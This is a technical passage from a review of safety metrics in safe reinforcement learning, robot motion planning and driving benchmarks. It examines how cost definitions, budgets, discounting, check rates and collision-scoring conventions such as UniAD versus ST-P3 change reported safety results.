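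More detailed rules followed in ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), which specifies methods for measuring and analysing contact forces, and the characteristics of the measuring devices. The revised robot safety standard, ISO 10218:2025, integrates the main safety premises of ISO/TS 15066 and some of these methods, according to *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The standard requires physical measurements and doesn't accept simulations instead. In practice, testers combine the documents. For example, Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* takes the requirements from the 2025 standard, the limits from ISO/TS 15066 and the test methods from ISO/PAS 5672. Hartmann and colleagues still list frequency response among the parameters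 that must be strictly standardised for laboratories to reproduce each other's results.

Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks fall far short of this. Even if Safety Gym recorded the contact force at every 2-millisecond physics step, it would get only 500 readings per second, half of DGUV's minimum.

### AutoCost

A yes-or-no cost may also make safe behaviour harder to learn, because a robot about to enter a hazard gets the same cost of 0 as one far away. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) argue in *AutoCost* that such costs keep algorithms from reaching zero violations. They trained Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. The average cost fell to 0.5 when the limit was 0.5 per episode, but neither algorithm reached zero when the limit was zero.

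This may be because the measured cost is often zero when violations are rare. The algorithms updated the policy after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If one episode in a hundred contains a violation, roughly 74% of these batches contain none, so nothing in them pushes the policy further from the hazards.

He et al. first tried negative cost limits. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but lost much of its reward. Negative limits made no difference for PPO-Lagrangian. They then designed costs by hand, using the distance d_t to the nearest obstacle.

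| Cost at step t | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance approached, or 0 when moving away: max(d_{t−1} − d_t, 0) | zero violations, poor reward | almost zero violations, satisfactory reward |
| Change in distance: d_{t−1} − d_t | violations remain | violations remain |
| 1 if d_{t−1} − d_t ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | zero violations, very poor reward | almost zero violations, very poor reward |

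The second cost fails because the intermediate distances cancel when the changes are added up, leaving only the first distance minus the last. A robot can therefore drive through a hazard and offset the added cost by driving away again.

The third cost is binary, and CPO still reached zero violations with it. This cost is extremely cautious because it penalises every step towards an obstacle, however far away the obstacle is. It also depends on the length of the time step in a way that the first cost doesn't, because halving the time step roughly doubles the number of steps towards an obstacle but leaves the total distance moved towards it the same.

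AutoCost automates the search for a better cost. It adds an "intrinsic" cost to the environment's own cost. A neural network with 41 parameters computes this intrinsic cost from the robot's readings of nearby obstacles. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains both algorithms with each. It keeps the 10% that lead to the fewest violations, randomly alters their parameters to create the next generation, and repeats. On the Goal task with hazards and the Point robot, the search took 54 hours.

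He and colleagues then tested the best network without further changes. The Point robot had to reach goals or push a box, among either hazards or pillars. In all four combinations, both algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, reached zero violations with the added cost but not without it. The same was true of the wheeled Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian meaningfully reached zero, because CPO never learned the task. The added cost also lowered the reward.

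The network learned to assign a cost to positions just outside a hazard, so it acted as a safety margin. A margin set by hand, at three times the normal size, also led to zero violations, but with less reward. Neither algorithm ever reduced the combined cost to zero, so that cost kept pushing both away from hazards after the real violations had stopped.

This is good evidence that a warning before the boundary helps, but weaker evidence against binary costs. The paper's main text attributes the problem to indicator costs, but its appendix gives the hazard cost as max(0, R − d), where R is the hazard's radius and d is the distance to the hazard. That cost is graded, and only the pillar cost is binary. If the appendix is right, the graded cost failed to reach zero in the hazard tasks, just as the binary cost did with pillars. Both costs are zero until the robot is already in violation. A binary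 cost can also give a warning if the designer draws the circle larger than the hazard.

The discrepancy also affects how to interpret the average cost. An average of 0.5 per episode means one unsafe step every two episodes if the cost is binary, but it could mean ten unsafe steps per episode, each 5 cm deep, if the cost is graded.

Sometimes nobody can write down a cost function, whether binary or graded. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses this case by training a model on sparsely labelled data to estimate how much each decision affects safety. This is another way to give the learning algorithm more detail than the labels contain.

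### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, used costs that change gradually over a wide region. Their method gives the policy the remaining cost budget as an input and replaces the normal task signal with a fixed penalty once the budget is used up. The aim is to keep every episode within the budget, not just the average across episodes.

In one task, the policy has to swing a pendulum upright while keeping away from an angle of 25° to one side. With θ now standing for the pendulum's angle from upright in degrees, the cost is

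$$l = 1 - \frac{|\theta - 25|}{50} \quad \text{for } -25 \le \theta \le 75,$$

and zero elsewhere. The budget is 30.

| Angle | Cost per step | Steps that use up the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 25° | 1 | 30 |
| 0° (upright) | 0.5 | 60 |
| 70° | 0.1 | 300 |

A binary cost over the same range would allow 30 steps at any of these angles. With the graded cost, the budget doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds.

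The shape of the cost can even determine which policies stay within budget. Sootla and colleagues apply the same formula to the first pole of a double pendulum, which the policy has to balance for up to 200 steps on a budget of 40. Keeping that pole exactly upright for all 200 steps would cost 100, while leaning it 15° away from the unsafe angle would cost 0.2 per step, or 40 in total. With a binary cost, the total would be 200 in either position, so leaning the pole slightly would not reduce it.

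A cost that looks graded can also behave almost like a binary one. In one robot-arm task, the published cost is 100 minus 50 times the distance to the centre of the unsafe region, for distances up to 0.5. It jumps from 0 to 75 at the edge and rises only to 100 at the centre. A single step in the region would exceed the task's budget of 10. The reported averages, about 18 for an unconstrained policy and 4.5 for Sauté, make more sense if the code divides the cost by 100. The budget would then allow 10 to 13 steps in the region.

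Sootla and colleagues didn't train the same task with both kinds of cost, so their results don't show which is better for learning. But their method adds a complication to the effect of the check rate. In their experiments, the policy observes the remaining share of the budget z, which changes by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{l_t}{d},$$

where d is the budget. Normally, checking a finished policy more often changes only its score. Here, if the checks came twice as often and d stayed the same, z would fall about twice as fast for the same motion. The policy would observe a smaller remaining budget and might act differently, even though nobody had retrained it. Multiplying each cost by the step length, and stating the budget in the same units, would prevent this.

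## From per-step costs to an episode score and a budget

An episode's costs can be summed into one score or combined by another rule, and changing the step length affects each rule differently.

### Six scores for the same motion

Let c_t be the binary cost at check t in an episode with T checks. The sum is Σc_t, and the cost rate is that sum divided by T. The discounted sum is Σγᵗc_t, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Another score is 1 if any cost in the episode was 1 and 0 otherwise, and its average over many episodes estimates the probability of any violation. The maximum makes sense only for a graded cost, such as depth inside a hazard. The number of excursions is the number of unbroken runs of unsafe checks.

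Now halve the step by adding a check midway between every two existing ones, and leave the motion as it was.

| Score | Effect of halving the step |
|---|---|
| Sum | about doubles |
| Cost rate | stays about the same |
| Discounted sum, same γ per step | rises for violations early in the episode, falls for later ones |
| Probability of any violation | stays the same or rises towards the true value |
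| Maximum | stays the same or rises towards the true peak |
| Number of excursions | stays the same or rises, because the new checks can catch brief excursions and brief safe gaps |

The discounted sum changes least intuitively when the check rate doubles. An excursion that began at check k now begins at check 2k and contains twice as many unsafe checks, so its contribution is multiplied by about 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this factor drops below 1 at k = 69, or 1.4 seconds into the episode if the original rate was 50 Hz. An excursion that begins 10 seconds in keeps just over 1% of its former contribution.

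The right score depends on the harm. If damage builds up with time, as it does when a robot stands too close to a furnace, the sum of the per-step costs multiplied by the step length is a good choice. If the robot might knock a person over, the probability of any violation is a better measure. The metric EMCC uses the longest unbroken unsafe run, counted in steps, so that run length also doubles when the step is halved.

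### Safety Gym's case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues use the cost rate to judge a whole training run. They add up every cost from the first step of training to the last and divide by the number of steps. They admit that this choice is potentially controversial, but argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that the rate allows comparisons between runs of unequal length. It also has a simple link to the budget d. If ρ is the cost rate and T_ep the average episode length, the average training episode met the budget exactly when

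$$\rho\, T_{\text{ep}} \le d .$$

They also chose to count all costs rather than only those above the budget, because they assume that equal total costs typically mean equal risk.

Ray and colleagues mention two weaknesses of the cost rate. Averaging over a very long run can hide a bad start, and a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one. The reference scores in zifanwu's copy of Safety Gym show how much the training rate can differ from the final policy's rate. In the easier Push task with the Doggo robot, the unconstrained algorithm PPO ended with about 30 unsafe steps per episode, but its cost rate over training was 0.049, or 49 per thousand steps. In the Goal task with the Car robot, both figures were 54. A paper that reports a cost rate therefore has to specify whether the rate covers training or only the finished policy.

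The premise about equal risk seems reasonable for one robot in one task with a fixed step, if harm grows with time. It is much weaker across tasks. With the standard settings, 25 unsafe steps last 0.5 seconds for the Point robot, 1 second for the Car and 2.5 seconds for Doggo. Ray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by dividing each score by PPO's score in the same environment before averaging over environments. But they apply the same budget of 25 to all three robots.

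Tasks can also define cost differently. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of the cost in Safety-Gymnasium varies by task. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes one task where the cost inside a hazard is proportional to a distance, and another where the agent receives a constant cost when it crosses a boundary outwards. If the second task adds a cost of 1 per crossing, a total of 25 means 25 separate exits, whereas in the first task the same total could come from a single deep intrusion into a hazard.

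Dividing by the number of steps can make a robot look safer just because it stands still. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to reach a goal, crossing two hazards on the way, and then stands still for another 80. Its cost rate at the end is a fifth of what it was on arrival, although the trip was no safer. For a delivery robot, unsafe seconds per delivery might be a better measure.

### The units of a budget

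The usual budget of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe in a 1,000-step episode, but 5% in a 500-step one. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses both lengths, limiting episodes to 500 steps in its navigation tasks and 1,000 in its walking and swimming tasks.

The share can vary even within one paper. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) lists these settings, to which the last column adds the allowed share of unsafe steps, assuming a cost of 0 or 1 per step:

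| Task | Steps per episode | Budget | Allowed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PointGoal, PointPush | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| PointCircle | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| AntCircle | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The budget of 5 looks the strictest but is four times as lenient as the budget of 25.

Many algorithms learn a discounted cost, and then the share that a budget allows depends on the discount factor as well. The paper from Ubisoft on specifying behaviour through constraints gives the formula for binary costs. It defines

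$$Z(\gamma, T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t , \qquad \tilde d = \frac{d}{Z(\gamma, T)} ,$$

where T is now the index of the last step, so an episode of 1,000 steps has T = 999. The expected discounted cost equals Z times the probability that the agent is unsafe at a randomly drawn step, with earlier steps more likely to be drawn. Dividing the budget by Z therefore gives the desired frequency of unsafe steps. Without discounting, Z is simply the number of steps, and a budget of 25 becomes 0.025. With γ = 0.99, Z is about 100, and the same budget becomes 0.25.

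A designer can also start by specifying how often the agent must meet each requirement. In one Ubisoft task, the agent had to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and look at a marker 90% of the time. When the researchers used fixed penalties instead, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that met both requirements and did its task well. With a third requirement, none of 343 combinations did. For their constrained agents, the researchers averaged the cost over a batch of steps without discounting, so early and late steps counted equally.

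The walking tasks in zifanwu's code show how a budget can mislead when its units are missing. The cost at each step is the robot's speed, and the budget for the four-legged Ant is 103.115. The code discounts the test cost with γ = 0.99, so for a full episode of 1,000 steps the budget corresponds to an average speed of about 1.03 m/s. A reader who took it for a plain sum over 1,000 steps would get 0.10 m/s. Because of the discounting, the second half of the episode carries only 0.7% of the total weight, so a robot could walk slowly for 500 steps and then run as fast as it can with little effect on the test cost.

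### Correcting a budget for the discount

For the Safety Gym tasks, the same code scores finished policies by a plain sum but trains them with a discounted estimate of future cost. It therefore has to convert the budget, and it uses

$$d_\gamma = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

where T is again the number of steps. Liu and colleagues give this formula in the appendix to their CVPO paper and state the assumption behind it: a violation is equally likely at every step. Each step then has an expected cost of d/T, and the rest of the formula adds up the discount weights.

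Suppose someone doubles the step from 0.02 to 0.04 seconds and halves the number of steps, so that an episode still lasts 20 seconds.

| Settings | Steps | γ | d | Converted budget | Allowed unsafe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0.99 | 25 | 2.50 | 0.5 s |
| Longer step, nothing else changed | 500 | 0.99 | 25 | 4.97 | 1 s |
| Discount also corrected | 500 | 0.99² | 25 | 2.51 | 1 s |
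| Discount and budget corrected | 500 | 0.99² | 12.5 | 1.26 | 0.5 s |

Squaring γ gives a cost the same weight after the same number of seconds and brings the converted budget back to about 2.5. However, the policy may still spend twice as long in hazards, because each unsafe step now lasts twice as long. Restoring the original limit also requires halving d.

The assumption of equal probability matters when an algorithm measures discounted cost from the start of the episode. If all 25 unsafe steps come at the beginning, their discounted sum is 22.2, far above the converted budget of 2.5, but if they begin at step 500, it is only 0.15. The code by zifanwu mostly avoids this problem because it compares the budget with an average over stored states from all parts of past episodes, so a late violation is still in the near future of some of those states.

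### Expected cost and the chance of any violation

A budget on expected cost limits how much of an episode may be unsafe, but many people want to know how likely it is that anything goes wrong at all. The two are related. With a binary cost, let N be the number of unsafe checks in an episode. If there is any violation, N is at least 1, so

$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

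The last factor is the average number of unsafe checks in an episode that has at least one. It grows as the checks get closer together, while the probability settles at its true value. Take a policy that crosses one hazard for 0.4 seconds in one episode out of a hundred and is otherwise safe:

| Check rate | Expected cost | Chance of any violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 Hz | 0.2 | 0.01 |
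| 500 Hz | 2 | 0.01 |

At 500 Hz, the expected cost bounds the probability by 2, which says nothing.

*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) starts from the requirement that an entire episode stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. By the inequality above, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ guarantees this. This condition is stricter than the requirement, and how much stricter depends on the length of the time step. The policy in the table meets the probability requirement for δ = 0.01. To meet the stricter condition too, it would have to enter the hazard 20 times less often at 50 Hz and 200 times less often at 500 Hz.

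The usual budget of 25 has the opposite problem, since it lets a policy violate the safety condition in every episode. Chen and Paternain consider such budgets generally unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

Researchers still prefer sums because they are easier to train with. A requirement on the whole episode gives the algorithm a single yes or no after perhaps 1,000 decisions, which makes the estimated gradient very noisy. Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that rewards the agent at each step only if it has stayed safe throughout a sliding window of recent steps. A window of one step gives the sum, and a window as long as the episode gives the probability that the whole episode is safe. They report that their method balanced reward and safety better than either extreme in six simulated tasks.

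Their theorem allows an average of δ windows with a violation, whatever the window length. Intermediate lengths can therefore be stricter than either extreme. One unsafe step in the middle of an episode affects one window of length one, ten windows of length ten, and one window that covers the whole episode. Their algorithm is less affected, because it adjusts the weight on safety according to how many episodes were safe throughout. The window length is counted in steps, so it also needs adjusting whenever the time step changes.

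### Planners that add up collision probabilities

The same inequality applies to motion planning. If a robot's position is uncertain, a planner can calculate the probability p_i of a collision at each of k points along a path, but the user wants to limit the risk of the whole path. Many planners add the probabilities. By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, the chance of a collision at any of the points is at most Σp_i. This sum equals the expected binary cost with one check per point, so it also grows with the number of checks. Other planners treat the collisions as independent and calculate the path's risk as 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

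With a 1% probability at each check, the results are:

| Checks along the path | Sum | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 87% |

The real risk could be 1% in both rows. If the uncertainty comes from a constant error in the robot's estimate of its position, there might be a 1% chance that the robot is in collision at every check and a 99% chance that it is in collision at none.

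*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) proves that this can get arbitrarily bad. With Gaussian uncertainty, every point on a fixed path has a collision probability of at least some ε > 0. The sum over k points is at least kε, so it tends to infinity as k grows, and the formula that assumes independence tends to 1. With enough points, a planner that uses either formula rejects every path, no matter how safe it is.

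They also measured the error in simulation. In one two-dimensional example with about a hundred points, the true collision risk was 1.0%. Adding the probabilities at each point gave 22.7%, and treating them as independent gave 20.4%. A method that estimates each probability given that the robot has not yet collided gave 2.0%. In a three-dimensional example with a robot that has inertia, this method gave 0.59% when the true risk was about 0.66%, so it can underestimate the risk.

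Using fewer points doesn't solve the problem, because the planner then ignores collisions between points. Even the sum can therefore be lower than the real risk, as *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which a sparse grid can invalidate the bound and a dense one widens the gap between the bound and the true probability. The sum alone doesn't show which error is larger.

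The errors between points show up in tests. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) simulated 100 noisy executions of each planned path and accepted a path if its collision rate was at most 1.5 times the limit. More than 85% of cases passed in each of the two test environments when collisions were checked only at the planned points, but 82.2% passed in one environment when they were checked over the continuous motion.

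Some planners limit the risk at each position separately and never combine the values. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) argues that this doesn't properly bound the chance of a collision over the whole path. With a limit of 1% at each of 100 positions, the total risk could be anything from 1% to 100%.

An overestimate of the risk may make the path only a little longer than necessary. Janson and colleagues note that the tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off so fast that moving slightly further from an obstacle reduces the risk a lot. But if the extra clearance closes a narrow passage, the robot has to take a long detour or finds no path at all.

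### Better estimates of the risk of a whole path

Janson and colleagues' remedy is to simulate complete executions and count the fraction that collide. This handles the dependence between points automatically, and the simulation can check for collisions more finely than the planner does. Estimating the risk of rare collisions would normally require many runs, so the method pushes the simulated robot towards the obstacles and weights each run to correct for the push. The planner enlarges or shrinks the obstacles until the estimated risk matches the target. Excluding some advance preparation, planning and estimation together took roughly 5 to 15 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

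Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, add up the probability of entering a collision for the first time during each interval, rather than the probability of being in collision at each instant. A robot can have only one first collision, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up exactly to the total risk. They approximate the chance that the robot has stayed safe up to a given interval because it is difficult to calculate. Shorter intervals make their estimate more accurate but make the sum of per-instant probabilities less accurate.

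Another option is to subtract the overlap. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) uses Hunter's inequality, which in its simplest form is

$$P(\text{any violation}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(A_i) - \sum_i P(A_i \cap A_{i+1}),$$

where A_i is a violation at check i. The right-hand side is in fact the expected number of excursions, because a run of m unsafe checks contains m − 1 neighbouring pairs. The expected number of excursions is therefore a tighter bound on the chance of a violation than the expected cost, and for smooth motion it does not keep growing with the check rate. In the example of the constant position error, it gives 1% for any number of checks. For Brownian motion the count would diverge, and the 2022 paper instead bounds the risk over whole intervals with the mirror argument described earlier.

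*Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) presents a planner that models how uncertainty about the robot's state changes between time steps and uses barrier functions to keep the risk within its limit. In checks of the planned paths between time steps, this planner stayed within the risk limits more reliably than its discrete-time counterpart. It also reached the goal without a collision more often.

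### Limits on the worst episodes

A policy can have a low average cost and still have a few very unsafe episodes. Suppose policy A is unsafe at 25 steps in every episode, while policy B is safe in 95% of episodes and unsafe at 500 steps in the other 5%. Both have an average cost of 25 and meet the usual budget.

Ray and colleagues mention two kinds of constraint from earlier work that distinguish policy A from policy B. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level C. With C = 100, this probability is zero for A and 5% for B. The other kind limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average total cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. For the worst 5%, this average is 25 for A and 500 for B.

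Both constraints still count steps. If the checks are twice as frequent, the worst-case averages become 50 and 1,000, and C has to double to keep its meaning. C = 1 doesn't need to change, because the chance constraint then limits the probability of any violation. Constraints on the tail also need more data, since 100 test episodes contain only five from the worst 5%.

### Labels for whole trajectories

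When the cost function and the budget are both unknown, Low and Kumar's TraCeS method can learn from a single safe-or-unsafe label for each recorded run.

Its model gives every step t a score q_t between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the trajectory is safe:

$$\hat P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} q_t .$$

A score of 1 means that the step left this probability unchanged, and a low score means that the step made the trajectory much more likely to be unsafe. Training adjusts the scores until their products match the labels. Since no score exceeds 1, a later step cannot make up for an earlier one. Low and Kumar consider this a mild restriction because the common benchmarks have no negative costs.

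The policy then has to keep the share of safe trajectories at or above a level d, which they set to 0.9. To use standard algorithms, they take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and add a discount:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log q_t\right] \ge \log d .$$

Without the discount, satisfying this condition guarantees that the average estimated probability is at least d, but the discount removes that guarantee. Suppose that the step 300 steps into every episode has a score of 0.5 and all other steps have a score of 1. Half of the trajectories should then be unsafe, but with γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is −0.03, well above log 0.9, which is −0.11.

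In tests, TraCeS performed close to an algorithm that knew the true costs and budget. A script produced the labels by comparing each trajectory's total cost with a hidden budget, so the labels depended on step length. Labels from people watching a video would not, but the learned scores still would. If a model gives 0.999 to each of 100 steps, the estimated probability of safety is 90%. If the step length is halved and the model gives the same score to each of the 200 steps, the estimate falls to 82% for the same motion. Taking the square root of every score would correct this.

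### Merging excursions into events

People who review safety incidents usually count events. If a robot brushes against someone's arm, loses contact for a moment and touches it again, most people would call that one incident, but a program that counts unbroken runs of contact would count two. A count of events therefore needs a rule for how long a safe gap must be to separate two events.

Suppose a robot is unsafe from 2.00 to 2.30 seconds, from 2.34 to 2.50 seconds and from 9.00 to 9.40 seconds. Checks at 50 Hz count three excursions. Checks at 10 Hz have a 40% chance of landing in the 0.04-second gap, so they count three excursions in some runs and two in others. A rule that merges excursions less than 0.25 seconds apart gives two events at both rates.

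The minimum gap has to be in seconds, because "at least five safe steps" means 0.1 seconds at 50 Hz and 0.5 seconds at 10 Hz. It should also span at least a few check intervals at the slowest rate in the comparison. If sensor noise makes the readings flicker, a second threshold helps. An excursion then begins when the robot enters the hazard but ends only when it is, say, 2 cm clear of the edge.

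When a program both merges nearby events and discards very short ones, the order of these steps can change the count. For example, with a minimum duration of 0.1 seconds, two 0.04-second excursions that are 0.05 seconds apart count as one 0.13-second event if the program merges first, but as no events if it discards first.

Merging can also hide how bad an event was. A robot that bumps into a person five times a second for a minute causes only one event under the 0.25-second rule, so the event count needs to be reported with the total unsafe time.

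## The same recordings scored in different ways

Researchers have scored the same driving plans, and the same recordings of patients' blood oxygen, by several rules, so any difference between the scores comes from the rules. This only works if they apply every rule to the same data and the recording's time steps are no longer than the shortest that any rule uses. The method can't show how a policy would behave if it were trained on one rule instead of another.

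### Six checks in three seconds

Much of the driving evidence comes from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. Annotators marked the surrounding road users with boxes twice per second of driving, as *EgoFSD* (2024) describes. In an open-loop test, a planner receives the sensor data up to some moment and outputs a plan for the next three seconds, usually as six waypoints half a second apart, but no car follows the plan. In the collision check that Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023) describe in *GPT-Driver*, the software places a box the size of the car on each waypoint and tests whether it overlaps another road user's recorded box.

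The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the plan is, so researchers can save the plans once and score them as often as they like. This also makes the test unrealistic, because a real driver might brake for the planner's car.

Checking for collisions at intervals can miss brief ones. Suppose a plan leads head-on into an oncoming car, both cars are 4.5 m long, and their closing speed is 25 m/s. The boxes representing the cars pass through each other in this test, so they overlap for 9/25 = 0.36 s. With random timing, checks every half second detect the overlap 72% of the time, and checks every second detect it 36% of the time.

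### Two conventions for the average

Let p₁ to p₆ be the share of plans that overlap another road user at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 seconds. Papers report a collision rate for 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the average of these three numbers. *ActiveAD* (2024) gives the formulas for the two common conventions, each named after a planner that learns from camera images. For k = 1, 2 or 3 seconds,

$$C_k^{\text{UniAD}} = p_{2k}, \qquad C_k^{\text{ST-P3}} = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{2k} p_i .$$

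The UniAD convention takes the rate at that instant, and the ST-P3 convention averages all the instants up to it. VAD, another camera-based planner, follows ST-P3. Averaging over the three values of k gives

$$\bar C^{\text{UniAD}} = \frac{p_2+p_4+p_6}{3}, \qquad \bar C^{\text{ST-P3}} = \frac{11(p_1+p_2)+5(p_3+p_4)+2(p_5+p_6)}{36}.$$

Plans tend to collide most often at 3 seconds, because errors grow with time. The check at 3 seconds has a weight of one third in the UniAD average but only one eighteenth in the ST-P3 average. However, the UniAD average leaves out half of the checks.

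Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, object that averaging over instants treats collisions at different moments as independent. They instead count a plan as colliding by time k if it has overlapped anything up to then. This applies the yes-or-no score for a whole episode to a three-second period. The table shows what a single plan would contribute to each average.

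| The plan overlaps a car at | UniAD | ST-P3 | Any overlap so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s only | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2.5 s only | 0 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 3.0 s only | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| All six instants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Published rates under both conventions exist for several planners. Mao and colleagues scored their own planner, GPT-Driver, both ways. Li and Cui (2024) collected the rates for the others in *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

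| Planner | UniAD convention | ST-P3 convention |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31% | 0.12% |
| GPT-Driver | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| VAD-Base | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| GenAD | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| PARA-Drive | 0.30% | 0.25% |

The ST-P3 convention cuts the rate by more than half for most of these planners, but not for PARA-Drive, which matches UniAD under the UniAD convention and has twice UniAD's rate under ST-P3. Perhaps PARA-Drive collides earlier in its plans, since the ST-P3 average gives earlier collisions more weight. The conventions also differ in which road users they count. UniAD's own scoring leaves out pedestrians, while Li and Cui include them when they score their planner the UniAD way, so not every gap in the table comes from the averaging.

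### Converting one convention into the other

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) separated these differences in *PARA-Drive* by starting from VAD's scoring and changing one thing at a time until it matched UniAD's.

| Scoring of VAD's plans | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| VAD's own scoring | 0.21% |
| Take the rate at each instant, without averaging over time | 0.51% |
| Also include plans with missing future frames | 0.44% |
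| Also leave out pedestrians | 0.38% |

The averaging has the largest effect. Weng and colleagues also list VAD's rates at the six instants as 0.10, 0.04, 0.16, 0.39, 0.61 and 1.11%. Putting these into the ST-P3 formula above gives the expected 0.21%.

The missing frames occur at the end of each drive, where the recording stops before the plan does. Li and colleagues found a complete three-second future for only 5,119 of the 6,019 validation samples, or 85%. VAD's scoring drops the incomplete samples, while UniAD's keeps them and counts each missing frame as free of collisions, which lowers the measured collision rate. Counting missing frames this way is the same mistake as treating a missing cost as 0 after a simulator crash.

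VAD's published rate of 0.21% was lower than UniAD's 0.31%. Under UniAD's scoring, VAD's rate is 0.38%, higher than the 0.27% for a version of UniAD that Weng and colleagues retrained after fixing a bug. If the scoring also skips the start of each drive, where the planners have no earlier images to use, both rates fall by about a third, to 0.27% for VAD and 0.17% for UniAD.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that the difference between 0.19% and 0.14% amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. I would put little weight on any ranking that rests on so few samples, whichever convention it uses.

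### Collisions that exist only on the grid

The collision check has a resolution in space as well as in time. Much of the early code divides the road into square cells half a metre wide, marks every cell that a road user occupies, and reports a collision if the planner's car covers a marked cell. It can therefore report a collision between two cars that are less than one cell apart but not touching.

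Zhai and colleagues tested this on the paths of the human drivers, who hit nothing while recording the data. The check registered collisions in 2.0% of the validation samples with 0.5 m cells and in 3.0% with 0.6 m cells. Even the lower rate is several times the collision rate of any planner in the table above. In one example they illustrate, the false collision disappears with 0.1 m cells.

The usual remedy, as Weng and colleagues describe it, is to leave out of the scoring any frame in which the human driver's path appears to collide. This removes many false alarms, but it also removes moments when the human driver passed close to something, which is when a planner is most likely to hit it.

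The box on each waypoint also keeps the direction the car had at the start of the plan, because the planners output positions without headings. If a car 4 m long has turned by 30°, its nose is 1 m to the side of where the check puts it. Li and colleagues estimate the heading from the waypoints instead. Weng and colleagues measured both errors on the human paths, this time averaging over the six instants and leaving out pedestrians. The false collision rate was 0.38% at first, 0.32% once the box turned with the car, and zero once the cells were also 0.1 m wide. When they then added pedestrians, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.40%, and VAD was ahead again at 0.30%.

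*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) found an even larger effect. It compared UniAD's planner with a hand-written one that samples candidate curves along the road and picks the one it ranks best.

| Planner | UniAD's collision test | Test by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD's planner | 0.28% | 0.53% |
| Hand-written planner | 0.75% | 0.14% |

Most of the hand-written planner's collisions under UniAD's coarse test come from two scenes in which the car stands still and the test puts the car's box in the wrong place. The reversal is therefore mainly due to a positioning error, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about time steps.

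The distance threshold for a collision also affects the measured rate. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) labels a plan as a collision if a road user comes within 1 m of the car. By that standard, the collision rates of four well-known planners range from 7.4% to 8.1%, with VAD at 7.7% and UniAD at 8.1%. UniAD's plans were labeled before its built-in correction step, so the comparison with 0.31% isn't exact, but that step can hardly explain the 26-fold difference.

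By contrast, that correction step changes the plans themselves, pushing waypoints away from places where the planner expects other road users. Li and colleagues scored UniAD with and without this step by the same rule. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share of plans that cross the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%.

### What newer driving tests do

Yang et al. (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, still report results under both old conventions in one table, and *ExploreVLA* (2026) also reports both. *OmniScene* (2025) replaces the grid with an exact test of whether two boxes intersect, accounts for heading, and rescores older planners the same way. *RiskStage* (2026) counts a collision if the boxes overlap at any sampled instant, then averages within each drive before averaging over drives, so a drive with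 few usable samples counts as much as one with many.

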